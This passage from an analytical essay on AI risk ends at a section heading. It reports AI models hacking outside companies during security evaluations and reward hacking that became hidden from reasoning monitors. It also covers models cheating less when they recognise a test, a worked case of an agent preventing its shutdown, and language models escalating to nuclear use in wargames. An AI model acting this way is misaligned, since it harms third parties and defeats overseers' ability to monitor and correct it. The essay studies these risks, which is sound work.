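An AI system can learn the wrong goal even when its developers reward exactly the right thing. This is called goal misgeneralisation. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it with a simple video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had earned the full reward in every training level. The failure became rarer when the researchers placed the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels.

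That remedy works when people know which two goals the training has failed to separate. In a game, someone can look at the screen and guess. With a large model trained on thousands of kinds of task, a great many goals would have earned the same scores, and nobody has listed them. One such goal may be pleasing whoever does the grading. In The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that models seem to develop something like a general concept of a grading authority and orient their behaviour around it, even when they are no longer in training. Such a model is indistinguishable from a diligent one while the grader watches everything, but the two would differ on work the grader cannot see or judge.

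### Conditions that training did not include

A system can also have the right goal and fail because the world has changed. A program that learned to forecast electricity demand from ordinary working weeks will do badly in the first week of a lockdown. It becomes less competent, unlike the agent in the coin game, which stayed competent but went to the wrong place. Incompetence is often easier to notice because the results look wrong to everyone. But if the forecast directly controls the supply, people may not notice the error until there is a power cut.

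Developers try to prevent such surprises by testing a model before they release it, but a test is itself an unusual condition, and a model may behave differently in it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut, and the model took it in 34% of attempts. When an extra line identified the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a low rate of cheating in a recognisable test is weaker evidence about ordinary use than it used to be.

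Rates also depend on who sets the test. In Gray Swan's scenarios, Fable 5.2 and another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, had the same rate, 4.1%, according to InternetUA. On the unfinished benchmark that peralice used, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. Both sets of figures may be correct, but a regulator who saw only one set would compare the two models differently from a regulator who saw only the other.

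### The penalty that Google applied by mistake

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read this text, known as the chain of thought, for signs of trouble. In one training run, Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of the run, while features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

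These percentages measure different things. If the 26% rise is in the number of hacks, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks that the model's text didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. An observer who counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by a quarter.

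Training made reasoning that mentioned a shortcut rarer by penalising it, but still rewarded the shortcuts themselves. The model need not have planned to deceive anyone for this to happen. Google wanted fewer shortcuts but unintentionally trained the model to describe them less often, which is another form of the electricity planner's problem.

There is fairly good evidence that the penalty was the cause. In a comparable run after Google had stopped the grader from seeing the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. But this was a small run that was not part of any released model, and Google analysed it afterwards rather than designing it as an experiment. The episode shows that one misplaced penalty can hide a fault from the people looking for it, but not that the fault did any damage or that the finished Gemini 4 Argon hides its conduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly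 and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites the episode as a reason Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and reports that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it.

### Four break-ins during security tests

Anthropic's incidents harmed outsiders. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts before publishing *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* in July 2026, but missed the fourth incident, from January. For its September assessment, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

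All four incidents happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and must break into a target machine to retrieve secret information. The same outside partner built all the exercises. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were within bounds. As is normal for such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic includes in its products.

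| Model | How it interpreted its situation | What it did to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated | It published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and entered a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It recognised a real company but assumed that this was the target, because the fictional target had the same name | It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
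| An internal research model | It tested the internet connection and decided that it had reached a replica of the entire internet | It broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic has not yet analysed this case in the same depth | It broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task |

In July Anthropic had largely accepted the models' written claims that they believed they were in a simulation. For the September assessment, it tested that explanation.

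Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change what it did. Only unambiguous evidence made it stop. The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs one at a time, without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system, which is good evidence that having an exercise to finish had biased the model's reading. Anthropic describes this as biased reasoning, and the model's willingness to continue despite the danger as recklessness.

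The other two models the researchers studied closely behaved differently. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model stopped, but this looks partly like luck, because it carried on in most reruns.

It is unclear where the bias came from. Baum argues that rewarding results can favour motivated reasoning even if nobody scores the reasoning. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Schoen describes research in which such reasoning grew as a model's incentives moved away from its stated values. Anthropic's own search only partly supports this explanation. It found biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but the rate did not rise as training went on, and the company could not identify a single root cause. It is easier to establish that conditions had changed, because Anthropic had never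 tested its models on an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within bounds.

These incidents establish premise 2 for small-scale harm, but they are not evidence that the models had larger goals. In each run, a single copy of a model pursued the exercise it had been given, and the company found no coordination between copies, no goals beyond the task and no attempt to conceal anything. This is the company's account of its own products, but it has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to its transcripts and employees for a separate investigation.

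### From a wrong objective to a catastrophe

A model that attacks a company to finish an exercise is still a long way from one that threatens a civilisation. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known argument for that further step, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed it under the name of instrumental convergence. Resources and advantages such as money, computing power, access to other systems and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a system that plans well may seek them whatever its goal is, malicious or not.

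Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing a month-long job if nobody interrupts it, but there is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off before it finishes. Its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Preventing the shutdown would raise that to 90%, whether the job is to design a vaccine or to sell shoes. An agent that chooses whatever makes success most likely will therefore prevent the shutdown if it can, even without any fear of death or dislike of its operators. If its objective is also slightly wrong, the people who would have corrected it can no longer do so.

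Sienicki and Sienicki stress that this reasoning is conditional, and they cite the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who has also tried to put a probability on it. A capable AI would seek power only if it planned far enough ahead for more resources to be useful, it could get them, and its objective contained nothing that outweighed the gain. For example, an agent that only has to finish a spreadsheet by noon would not benefit from controlling a power station. In the shutdown example, developers could remove the incentive by giving the agent an aversion to resisting shutdown that outweighs the 18-percentage-point gain in success. But they would have to instil that aversion by training, and it could go wrong in any of the ways that the original objective could.

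The 2026 incidents provide a little evidence on each side. During its exercise, Mythos 5 tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency because it needed to pay for a phone number to register an email address. Nobody had given it a goal involving money. This was small-scale resource-seeking, limited to what the next step required. The early version of Opus 4.6, on the other hand, tried to abandon its task and broke into outside systems after it found that it couldn't, and an agent that valued its continued operation would not have tried to leave.

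### Whether present systems have goals

In January 2025 Gowers objected to this whole way of speaking, arguing that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now counts his arguments from that period among people's first thoughts on the subject, which have well-known answers.

The evidence favours the view that present systems lack lasting goals of their own. In a risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) based part of its case for the model's safety on the absence of consistent dangerous goals. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's findings about a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, likewise reports no sign of unexpected coherent goals. It also reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of a set of coding problems that had no honest solution.

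A chess program wants nothing, but it will still take an opponent's queen, because it selects moves that lead to winning. Similarly, the models in Anthropic's incidents did not need goals of their own to do harm. The exercise gave them a goal, and they pursued it for 10 to 34 hours of active work in each run. So the objection does not refute premise 2.

The objection is much stronger against the claim that such failures could lead to catastrophe. To accumulate resources until people can no longer intervene, a system would need a goal that lasts for months or years, through many tasks and many attempts to correct it. No incident so far has involved such a goal. That could change as developers sell agents for longer and longer jobs, since an agent that runs a company's purchasing for a year must pursue the same goal all year. Developers may deliberately build systems with lasting goals, because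 customers will pay for them, before anyone can check what those goals are.

### Small errors that people found

Another objection is that the incidents happened but don't point to anything larger. Ross McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, treats the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models mainly as failures of ordinary security, as does Dinaburg of Trail of Bits. Analysts quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* add that neither company's models would have hacked anyone without prompting. Both points are fair, since the models had instructions to attack something and ordinary isolation would have kept the damage inside the test.

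Newer models did better when Anthropic rebuilt the central features of the incidents in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do to a real company.

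Given the 80% figure, the small number of incidents is also weak evidence of caution. The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July comprised six runs out of about 141,000, or one in 23,500. They were rare because most runs didn't combine an open connection, unstated boundaries and no solution within those boundaries. When researchers recreated that combination, Mythos 5 usually did the harmful thing. A company that gave similar agents broad access and vague instructions would make the combination common.

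People found these errors, but this also offers limited reassurance because nobody knows how many others they missed. The January break-in went unnoticed until August. Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe. When the company tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the harm as not real.

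## How one failure spreads through connected automated systems

The break-ins during Anthropic's security tests spread no further than a handful of outside organisations. That is not enough to support Premise 3, which says that some unintended harm could spread or build up faster than people correct it. A sudden failure can affect many systems in two ways. In a cascade, each failed system causes others to fail, as when an overloaded power line cuts out and its load shifts to neighbouring lines. In a common-cause failure, several systems fail together because they share a component or a flaw, even if none of them affects another.

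### Normal accidents

On 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the valves in their pipes closed. A relief valve then opened as designed to lower the pressure in the reactor, but it stuck open. A light in the control room showed only whether the relief valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

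None of these faults would have mattered much alone. The sociologist Charles Perrow made the accident central to his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). He concluded that "the system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019). He argued that such accidents become unavoidable when a system combines complex interaction and tight coupling.

A system is complex when its parts affect one another in ways that its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot see at the time. It is tightly coupled when each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can stop to think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a lecturer who falls ill can teach the class next week. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. In such systems, according to the summary in PSNet's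 *Normal Accidents* (2019), a major accident becomes more likely over time whatever managers do to increase safety.

Perrow used "normal" to mean that an accident follows from the nature of the system, not that it happens often. He pointed out that dying is normal, even though each person does it only once.

Charles Perrow doubted that more effort would solve the problem, for two reasons. Engineers usually respond to a failure by adding a backup or an alarm, but every addition is another part that can interact with the rest. The organisation in charge also has to work in two incompatible ways. Tight coupling leaves no time to argue, so it requires central command and strict obedience to procedure, but complex interaction requires people on the spot who can improvise.

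AI could make systems more complex and more tightly coupled. An agent that acts within seconds removes the slack that a slower human clerk provided, and nobody can list in advance all the ways one company's model might respond to another's. But Perrow thought that better organisation and technology had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled, so people can sometimes redesign a system until his theory no longer applies to it.

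### Organisations that seldom fail

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that ran dangerous equipment for years with very few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. *Organizing for Reliability*, an account from within this line of research, attributes these organisations' record less to machinery and backups than to a culture in which everybody pays attention to how events are unfolding and what they may be missing. On an American carrier, even a junior sailor who sees something wrong on the flight deck can stop a landing.

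Safety engineers have found fault with both schools. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the conclusions of high-reliability research are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) adds that participants in the debate confuse reliability with safety. A reliable part meets its specification every time, but it can still cause harm if the specification is unsafe.

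Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply Leveson's approach to AI. They treat an organisation and its machines as a set of controllers and the processes they control, then look for ways the whole system could move outside its safe limits. They point out that the system could become dangerous even if every AI in it operated exactly as its developers trained it. So far they have analysed only a simple arrangement and have left out systems with many AI agents, where one would most expect cascades.

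Accident records cannot easily settle the dispute between Perrow and the Berkeley group, because thirty years without an accident at a plant could mean that the organisation is excellent or that a normal accident has not happened yet. The high-reliability view has a particular weakness when applied to AI. Carrier crews practise the same procedures with the same aircraft for years, but a company that builds its work around an AI model may replace that model within months, and what its staff learned about how the old model failed may not apply to the new one.

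### When a cascade runs away

Suppose each failed system causes R others to fail on average. The first failure causes R more, those cause R² more, and so on, so the expected total is 1 + R + R² + R³ + ... Multiplying this series by R removes its first term, so the total minus R times the total equals 1. If R is below 1, the expected total is therefore 1/(1 − R).

| R | Expected number of failures, including the first |
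|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The last row assumes an unlimited number of systems. In a real network, a cascade ends when no systems are left to fail, or sooner if someone stops it.

The same loss of slack does far more damage close to the threshold. If a company cuts spare capacity to save money and raises R from 0.5 to 0.6, the expected total rises from 2 failures to 2.5. If the same cut raises R from 0.89 to 0.99, the expected total rises from about 9 to 100. Managers who had made many such cuts without trouble would have little warning that the next one would do much more damage.

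Cascades also vary widely around their average size. If each failed system brings down others independently and at random, about 41% of cascades at R = 0.9 stop at the first failure, while a few very large ones raise the average to 10 failures. Even at R = 1.5, about 42% die out. A run of small incidents is therefore weak evidence that a network is safe.

This arithmetic makes premise 3 more precise. R is the rate at which a failed system brings down others, multiplied by the time it stays connected. If a failed system brings down one other every two hours on average and engineers disconnect it after one hour, R is 0.5. If they take three hours, R is 1.5. Faster machines raise the rate and faster responses shorten the time, so R depends on how fast the machines are relative to the response.

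The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 shows how a problem can spread between automated systems. At 2.32 that afternoon, an American fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster, although there were few real buyers. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier one of similar size had taken more than five hours.

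The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, from its opening level, and much of the drop happened in five minutes. A few shares sold for a cent each. At 2.45 and 28 seconds, software at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Their price then began to recover, individual shares followed, and by about 3 o'clock most prices were back near their earlier levels. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

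This account comes from two American regulators, and some economists dispute how much the fund's sale mattered. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the market that day, and he pleaded guilty. Even if he contributed, neither he nor anyone else intended a crash of that size.

People cancelled the bad trades afterwards, but an automatic rule stopped the fall in futures. That counts against the simplest form of premise 3, in which machines cause harm at machine speed and only people can correct it. The rule worked because the exchange's staff had foreseen runaway prices, and because a market can stop for five seconds without hurting anyone.

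### Backups that fail together

Engineers protect vital functions with backups. If three backups each fail with probability 0.01, and their failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But if 5% of each backup's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once, the probability of that shared failure is 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000. The remaining failures are still independent and add less than one in a million, so the total probability is about one in 2,000, roughly 500 times higher than if all the failures were independent.

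Adding more backups barely helps if they all share a flaw. A fourth would leave the chance of total failure at about one in 2,000, compared with one in 100 million if all four were independent.

Institutions that rely on the same AI model can share its flaws without knowing it. Suppose a bank, its auditor and its regulator each use AI to catch mistaken payments, and each misses 1% of them. If their errors were independent, about ten out of ten million mistaken payments would get past all three. If 5% of each one's misses came from a flaw in a model that all three used, about 5,000 would get past. Each institution would still correctly measure its own error rate as 1%, so none would see the problem in its own figures.

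Shared flaws also make systems fail at the same time. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance in any year that their AI system fails for a week. If the failures are independent, about ten systems fail each year, and rarely more than 20, so the affected hospitals can send patients to their neighbours. If every failure comes from one shared model, nothing fails in 99 years out of 100, but in the other year all 1,000 systems fail together and no hospital has a working neighbour. The average is ten failures a year in both cases, so a government that looked only at averages would see no difference.

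Sienicki and Sienicki present shared models and decision pipelines as a possible way for failures to become correlated. The 5% used here is an illustration, and the true figure for AI could be far higher or lower. One large supplier may have better engineers than 1,000 separate hospitals could hire. In that case, sharing a model would make failures rarer but the worst failure bigger.

A faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, showed how large a common-cause failure can be. At 04.09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent the update to Windows computers that ran its protective software. The update relied on a 21st piece of input, but the software supplied only 20. Computers that tried to read the missing item crashed, and many crashed again whenever they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then the update had disabled about 8.5 million machines,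 according to Microsoft's estimate.

That was less than 1% of all Windows computers. But CrowdStrike's typical customers were large organisations that ran vital services, so airlines grounded flights, hospitals postponed operations and some American emergency call centres lost their systems. Technicians often had to go to a machine and delete the faulty file by hand. After ten days, about 99% of CrowdStrike's software was running again.

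No computer spread the fault to another, so R in the cascade calculation was close to zero. The damage came from CrowdStrike sending the same file to everyone at once. If it had first sent the file to 1% of those customers and waited, it might have disabled about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. AI developers could also release changes to their models gradually, but this would protect their customers less well, because a crash is obvious within minutes, while it would take longer to notice that a model had become slightly worse at judging loans.

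### Six days in November 2026

In November 2026 so many systems failed in one week that people began to suspect a single cause. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) collects what the affected organisations and the press reported about nine incidents, six of which follow.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Reported trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools | A hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
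| 13 November | Workday, which sells payroll software | Payroll and timekeeping | Programs at its disaster recovery site altered live data |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The network behind US air traffic control | Probably a new router in Arkansas |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Some payments between banks | A software bug in its own hardware |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified information | A patch for security flaws |
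| 17 November | Apple | The App Store, Apple Pay and other services | An internal update |

Nothing suggests that one of these failures caused another. *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Microsoft outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, ending at 11.10 a.m. Eastern time on 13 November. The FAA's trouble began more than four hours later. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies found no evidence of a link or a cyberattack, and that Microsoft said AI agents had not caused its outage.

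AI did play an indirect part in at least one case. In October it had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and organisations hurried to patch their systems before attackers could exploit the flaws. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after being patched, including at the NSA. Hochstein also mentioned reports that bank executives and the NSA had told Congress that patching had caused the outages more generally, but he found explicit evidence only for the NSA.

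The rush could still become a common cause of failure, because it makes thousands of organisations change vital software at the same time with less testing than usual. Waiting is also dangerous. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI makes attacks much easier and is not quite as good at repairing flaws as at exploiting them. In the same week, a start-up announced that it had used AI to help find another flaw in Java, a programming language that many large companies depend on.

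Two of the incidents also bear on Perrow's theory. Workday's trouble started at its disaster recovery site, which fits his warning that safety equipment can cause accidents. At the FAA, one new piece of equipment seems to have flooded a national network with 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds. The agency responded by keeping aircraft on the ground for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. Airlines cancelled 12,462 flights that day, by the FAA's count, and *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* (Richardson, 2026) puts the eventual total at nearly 20,000. The stop was expensive but safe because parked aircraft can wait, whereas an intensive care ward can't safely pause its work.

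### False alarms of nuclear attack

Military warning systems are more dangerous, because leaders may believe they will lose the ability to respond if they wait. Three false alarms came close to this situation and show what people contributed.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. A training simulation had got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, saw no missiles and ended the alert after about six minutes.

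On 3 June 1980, American screens again showed incoming missiles, but the numbers kept changing and differed from one command post to another. Bomber crews started their engines while officers compared the displays with the sensors, which showed no missiles. The officers decided that no attack was under way. Engineers later traced the fault to a 46-cent computer chip.

Soviet satellites produced the third alarm on 26 September 1983, when they signalled that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a malfunction. He reasoned that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. He later admitted he hadn't been certain. The satellites had misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile exhaust.

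Petrov could not have started a war alone, since his superiors and the Soviet leadership would have had to act on his report. But he made it much less likely that they would have only a few minutes to decide whether to retaliate. In all three cases, people doubted the alarm because it conflicted with what a radar or a second display showed, or with common sense about how wars start.

Their doubts made statistical sense. Suppose that a warning system gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, while a real attack, which it always detects, comes on one day in 100,000. The system will then give about 100 false alarms for every real one, so an officer who sees an alarm should put the chance of an attack at about 1%. A machine that acted on every alarm would be wrong about 99% of the times it acted, even though the warning system gives no false alarm on 99.9% of days.

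However, three correct judgements are too few to show that people reliably catch such errors. If people caught them only half the time, they would still catch three in a row one time in eight. Having a person present would not be enough either. If one AI system combined the satellite and radar data into a single assessment, the officer reading it would lose the independent check that Petrov had.

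### Language models in simulated crises

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). AI could still influence those decisions by interpreting warnings or drafting the options a leader sees. Researchers have therefore tested large language models, the kind of AI that produces text, in simulated crises.

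In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran a game with eight imaginary nations, all played by copies of one model. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and a separate model described the consequences. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up their weapons and in rare cases used nuclear ones. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with human experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China, and the two groups agreed on about half of 21 possible actions.

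Newer models have done worse in a longer game. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 crises. Each turn, both sides announced their intentions and then privately chose an action, which didn't have to match. Each model used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games. None chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

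Payne also built accidents into the game. Occasionally, the game replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was a mistake. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars in the study began this way. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the accident turned each into all-out war. Deliberate threats could lead to an unintended war in this way, because the further both sides have already escalated, the smaller the error needed to start one.

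Jensen and colleagues found far more restraint. They asked eight models single multiple-choice questions about 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, although the models chose to threaten nuclear use in 8% to 22%. Part of the difference from Payne's results arises because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons in each turn would use them at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games, and Payne's games averaged nearly 16 turns. Most of the gap remains, probably in large part because Payne's models played leaders who were trying to win and whose opponents were threatening them.

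Inconsistency may be a bigger problem than aggression in an AI adviser. When Jensen and colleagues gave models each escalation prompt five times, the models gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the prompts. For 24%, they chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked once would see a confident recommendation and not know that another run might have given a different one.

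The language a model reasons in can change its decision. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models play a game against an opponent who could not retaliate. In one version, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already certain to win, it launched a nuclear strike in 40% of runs when reasoning in English but never in Japanese. The set-up favours launching because it guarantees victory and the instructions do not mention civilians, so the rates are a poor guide to a real crisis.

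Touchent also found that five models from five companies launched in at least two-thirds of runs in every scenario and language, which matters more for common-cause failure. A defence ministry that bought advice from all five might mistake one shared opinion for five independent ones. But how much models agree depends on the question, because Jensen and colleagues found significant differences in escalation between 27 of the 28 pairs of models they compared.

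In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) think the alarm is premature. They replayed Rivera and colleagues' game with one small model and added a short instruction to consider ways of calming the crisis. The average escalation score fell by 57%, and the model stopped taking nuclear actions. Making the model's choices less random cut the score by up to 48%. These are large effects from simple changes, and any ministry that uses such models ought to try them. But a model so easily influenced may also be easy to push towards escalation. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, adding a few sentences about a threat to the nation's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three of the eight models choose nuclear options more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

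None of these studies shows how a government would behave with such a model advising it. A real leader can telephone the other side, consult allies or ask for the radar data. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and none of the studies tested the most capable models now on sale. The results are good evidence against letting a language model decide alone, which no nuclear power says it intends to do, but weaker evidence about the danger of using one as an adviser.

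### From an outage to a collapse

The damaged reactor at Three Mile Island never ran again, but the accident damaged no other plant. The other real failures described here all ended in recovery, within minutes for the false alarms and within days or weeks for the rest. In each of those cases, the failure had not disabled the means of correcting it. The Chicago exchange could still pause trading, and technicians could still reach the computers that CrowdStrike had disabled. Staff at some Indian airports wrote boarding passes by hand.

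A sudden collapse of civilisation would also have to disable those means, and for longer than people's reserves lasted. This would most likely happen through services that need one another to restart. Engineers need telephones to coordinate the repair of a power grid, telephone networks need electricity once their batteries run down, and petrol stations need electricity to pump fuel for the engineers' vans. Batteries and full tanks let these services run independently for a few hours. After a few weeks, they would depend heavily on one another, and R would have risen without any new fault. A month-long failure is therefore much more than 200 times as bad as the FAA's four-hour stop.

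No AI failure has come close to causing collapse. Forecasters count errors in infrastructure among the leading ways AI could do serious harm, but most of that harm would fall far short of collapse. Future failures could still be larger than any so far. If each failure causes exactly one more on average (R = 1), the chance that a cascade exceeds a given size falls only with the square root of that size, so cascades at least 100 times as large are only ten times as rare. In practice, the chance should fall faster with size, because people respond more forcefully to a national emergency than to a broken router.

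A society's ability to respond to a spreading failure would depend on what it had kept in reserve, including staff who remembered how to run things by hand. Societies can lose those reserves slowly, without any failure that reveals the loss.

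## Gradual loss of human control without any single failure

Premise 3 covers slow harm as well as sudden failure. People could lose their influence over the economy and the state even if every machine worked as its owner intended.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how humans might gradually lose control, and argues that the loss could become permanent even if no AI system seeks power or disobeys its makers.

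### Institutions that needed people

People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, go on strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' dependence on people has mattered more, because institutions that could not run without people have had to look after them. A car maker needs workers, for example, so it has to pay wages they can live on, whatever its owner thinks of them. This influence is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that did not need people.

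In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. The economy therefore consists mostly of people making things for other people, who can buy them because they work. If AI did the work for less than a living wage, households would lose most of the income they spend. Companies might then earn more by supplying one another's machines than by growing coffee for people who could no longer afford it.

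States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In August 1991, during a coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. A government with obedient automated forces would not face such a refusal. It would also depend less on an educated and fairly contented workforce if most of its revenue came from taxing AI companies.

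The claim about culture has less evidence. Ideas have needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and summarise could keep such a belief in circulation. Kulveit and colleagues' example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. News stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and even another company's model imitated it after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the episode did little harm.

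People could lose influence without anyone intending it. As in Critch and Russell's production web, companies that keep people in charge may lose business to faster rivals. A student who expects AI to read medical scans may decide not to train as a radiologist, and a few years later a hospital may have to buy the AI because it cannot find a radiologist. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. If those teams win the work but their output reflects human values less and less, people could begin to lose influence while they still appear to be doing the job.

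### Why one institution might not rescue another

The state could replace lost wages by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then come to depend on the state for their living just as the state stopped depending on them for revenue. Companies could also use their new wealth to shape laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

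The nearest real examples are rentier states, which live largely on income from oil or other resources. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for a tax on AI use, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where average incomes are well above the world average. These two monarchies are better evidence that a state with its own income can keep its citizens fairly comfortable while giving them little say in government.

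Norway is a counterexample because it was already a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. Today's democracies would also start with elections and courts in place. But Norway still needs Norwegians to teach, police, nurse and pay income tax, so it does not show what would happen to a democracy that barely needed its citizens' work or taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of what happens, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food. Neither is permanent by Sienicki and Sienicki's definition while people could still take power back.

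### Weakening until a modest shock is enough

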